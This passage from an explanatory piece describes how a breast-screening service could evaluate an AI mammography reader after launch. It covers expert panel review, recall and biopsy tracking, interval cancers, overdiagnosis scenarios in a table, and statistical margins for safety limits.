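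Label amalgamation is also a poor fit. Readers who agree that a scan is clear are sometimes wrong, as interval cancers can reveal, so the service shouldn't treat their agreement as the truth. Prediction-powered inference offers little if a cancer registry can cheaply supply outcomes for everyone. A random sample of 500 women would also contain only about nine cancers at the rate in Kelly and colleagues' English data.

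At launch, experts are most useful for judging whether the AI's recommendations make sense. The service could run the AI silently for a few weeks to set its threshold, then ask a panel that excludes the original readers to review the scans on which the AI and the readers disagreed, along with a random sample of the others. For each scan the AI flagged, the panel would say whether the AI had marked a real abnormality and whether a recall was reasonable given the woman's earlier scans. The service should delay the launch if the AI misses cancers that the whole panel can see. But if the AI flags a scan that looks normal to the panel, only later events can show whether the AI was right.

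In the first months, the service would track recalls, biopsies, and the size and type of the cancers found. Recalls and biopsies matter in themselves because they cause worry and sometimes injury. Finding more cancers would count only as a provisional success.

The service would then wait about two years to count interval cancers, and longer for the results of the next screening round. Deaths from breast cancer matter most, but there would probably be too few to compare. In the next round, two human readers should read the scans in both groups. If the AI read them, it could find the same kind of harmless tumors in the comparison group and make the two groups look alike.

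Suppose the AI group has 75 more cancers at the first screening, and the panel approves of nearly all the recalls. The early verdict is that the AI saves lives by finding cancers sooner. The table shows what later results would look like if that were true, and if all 75 were cancers that would otherwise never have come to light:

| Cancers among 50,000 women | Two readers | AI, found sooner | AI, harmless |
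|---|---|---|---|
| First screening | 250 | 325 | 325 |
| Interval cancers | 90 | 75 | 90 |
| Next screening | 245 | 185 | 245 |
| Total | 585 | 585 | 660 |

Sensitivity would rise in both cases, so the totals are more informative. The early verdict would be overturned if the AI group had no fewer interval cancers and no fewer cancers in the next round. The service could still reach the wrong conclusion by chance, because the difference between the totals has a margin of error of about 70 cancers.

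The service can also use interval cancers to test whether the AI is safe. It might decide in advance to withdraw the AI unless the results rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, the limit used in the Swedish MASAI trial. But with 90 interval cancers in each group, the plausible change would range from a fall of about 25 percent to a rise of about 34 percent. The service would therefore need to combine its results with those of other services, or accept that it can't rule out a moderate increase.

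Later results could also overturn an early complaint from the panel that the AI flags too many normal-looking scans. In Kelly and colleagues' data, 4.2 percent of women whom the AI flagged but whose screening found no cancer were diagnosed with cancer during up to 39 months of follow-up, compared with 0.8 percent of women it hadn't flagged. If the new service found a similar difference among women whose recalls its readers had blocked, some of the apparent false alarms would have been early warnings, though some of those cancers might never have caused harm.
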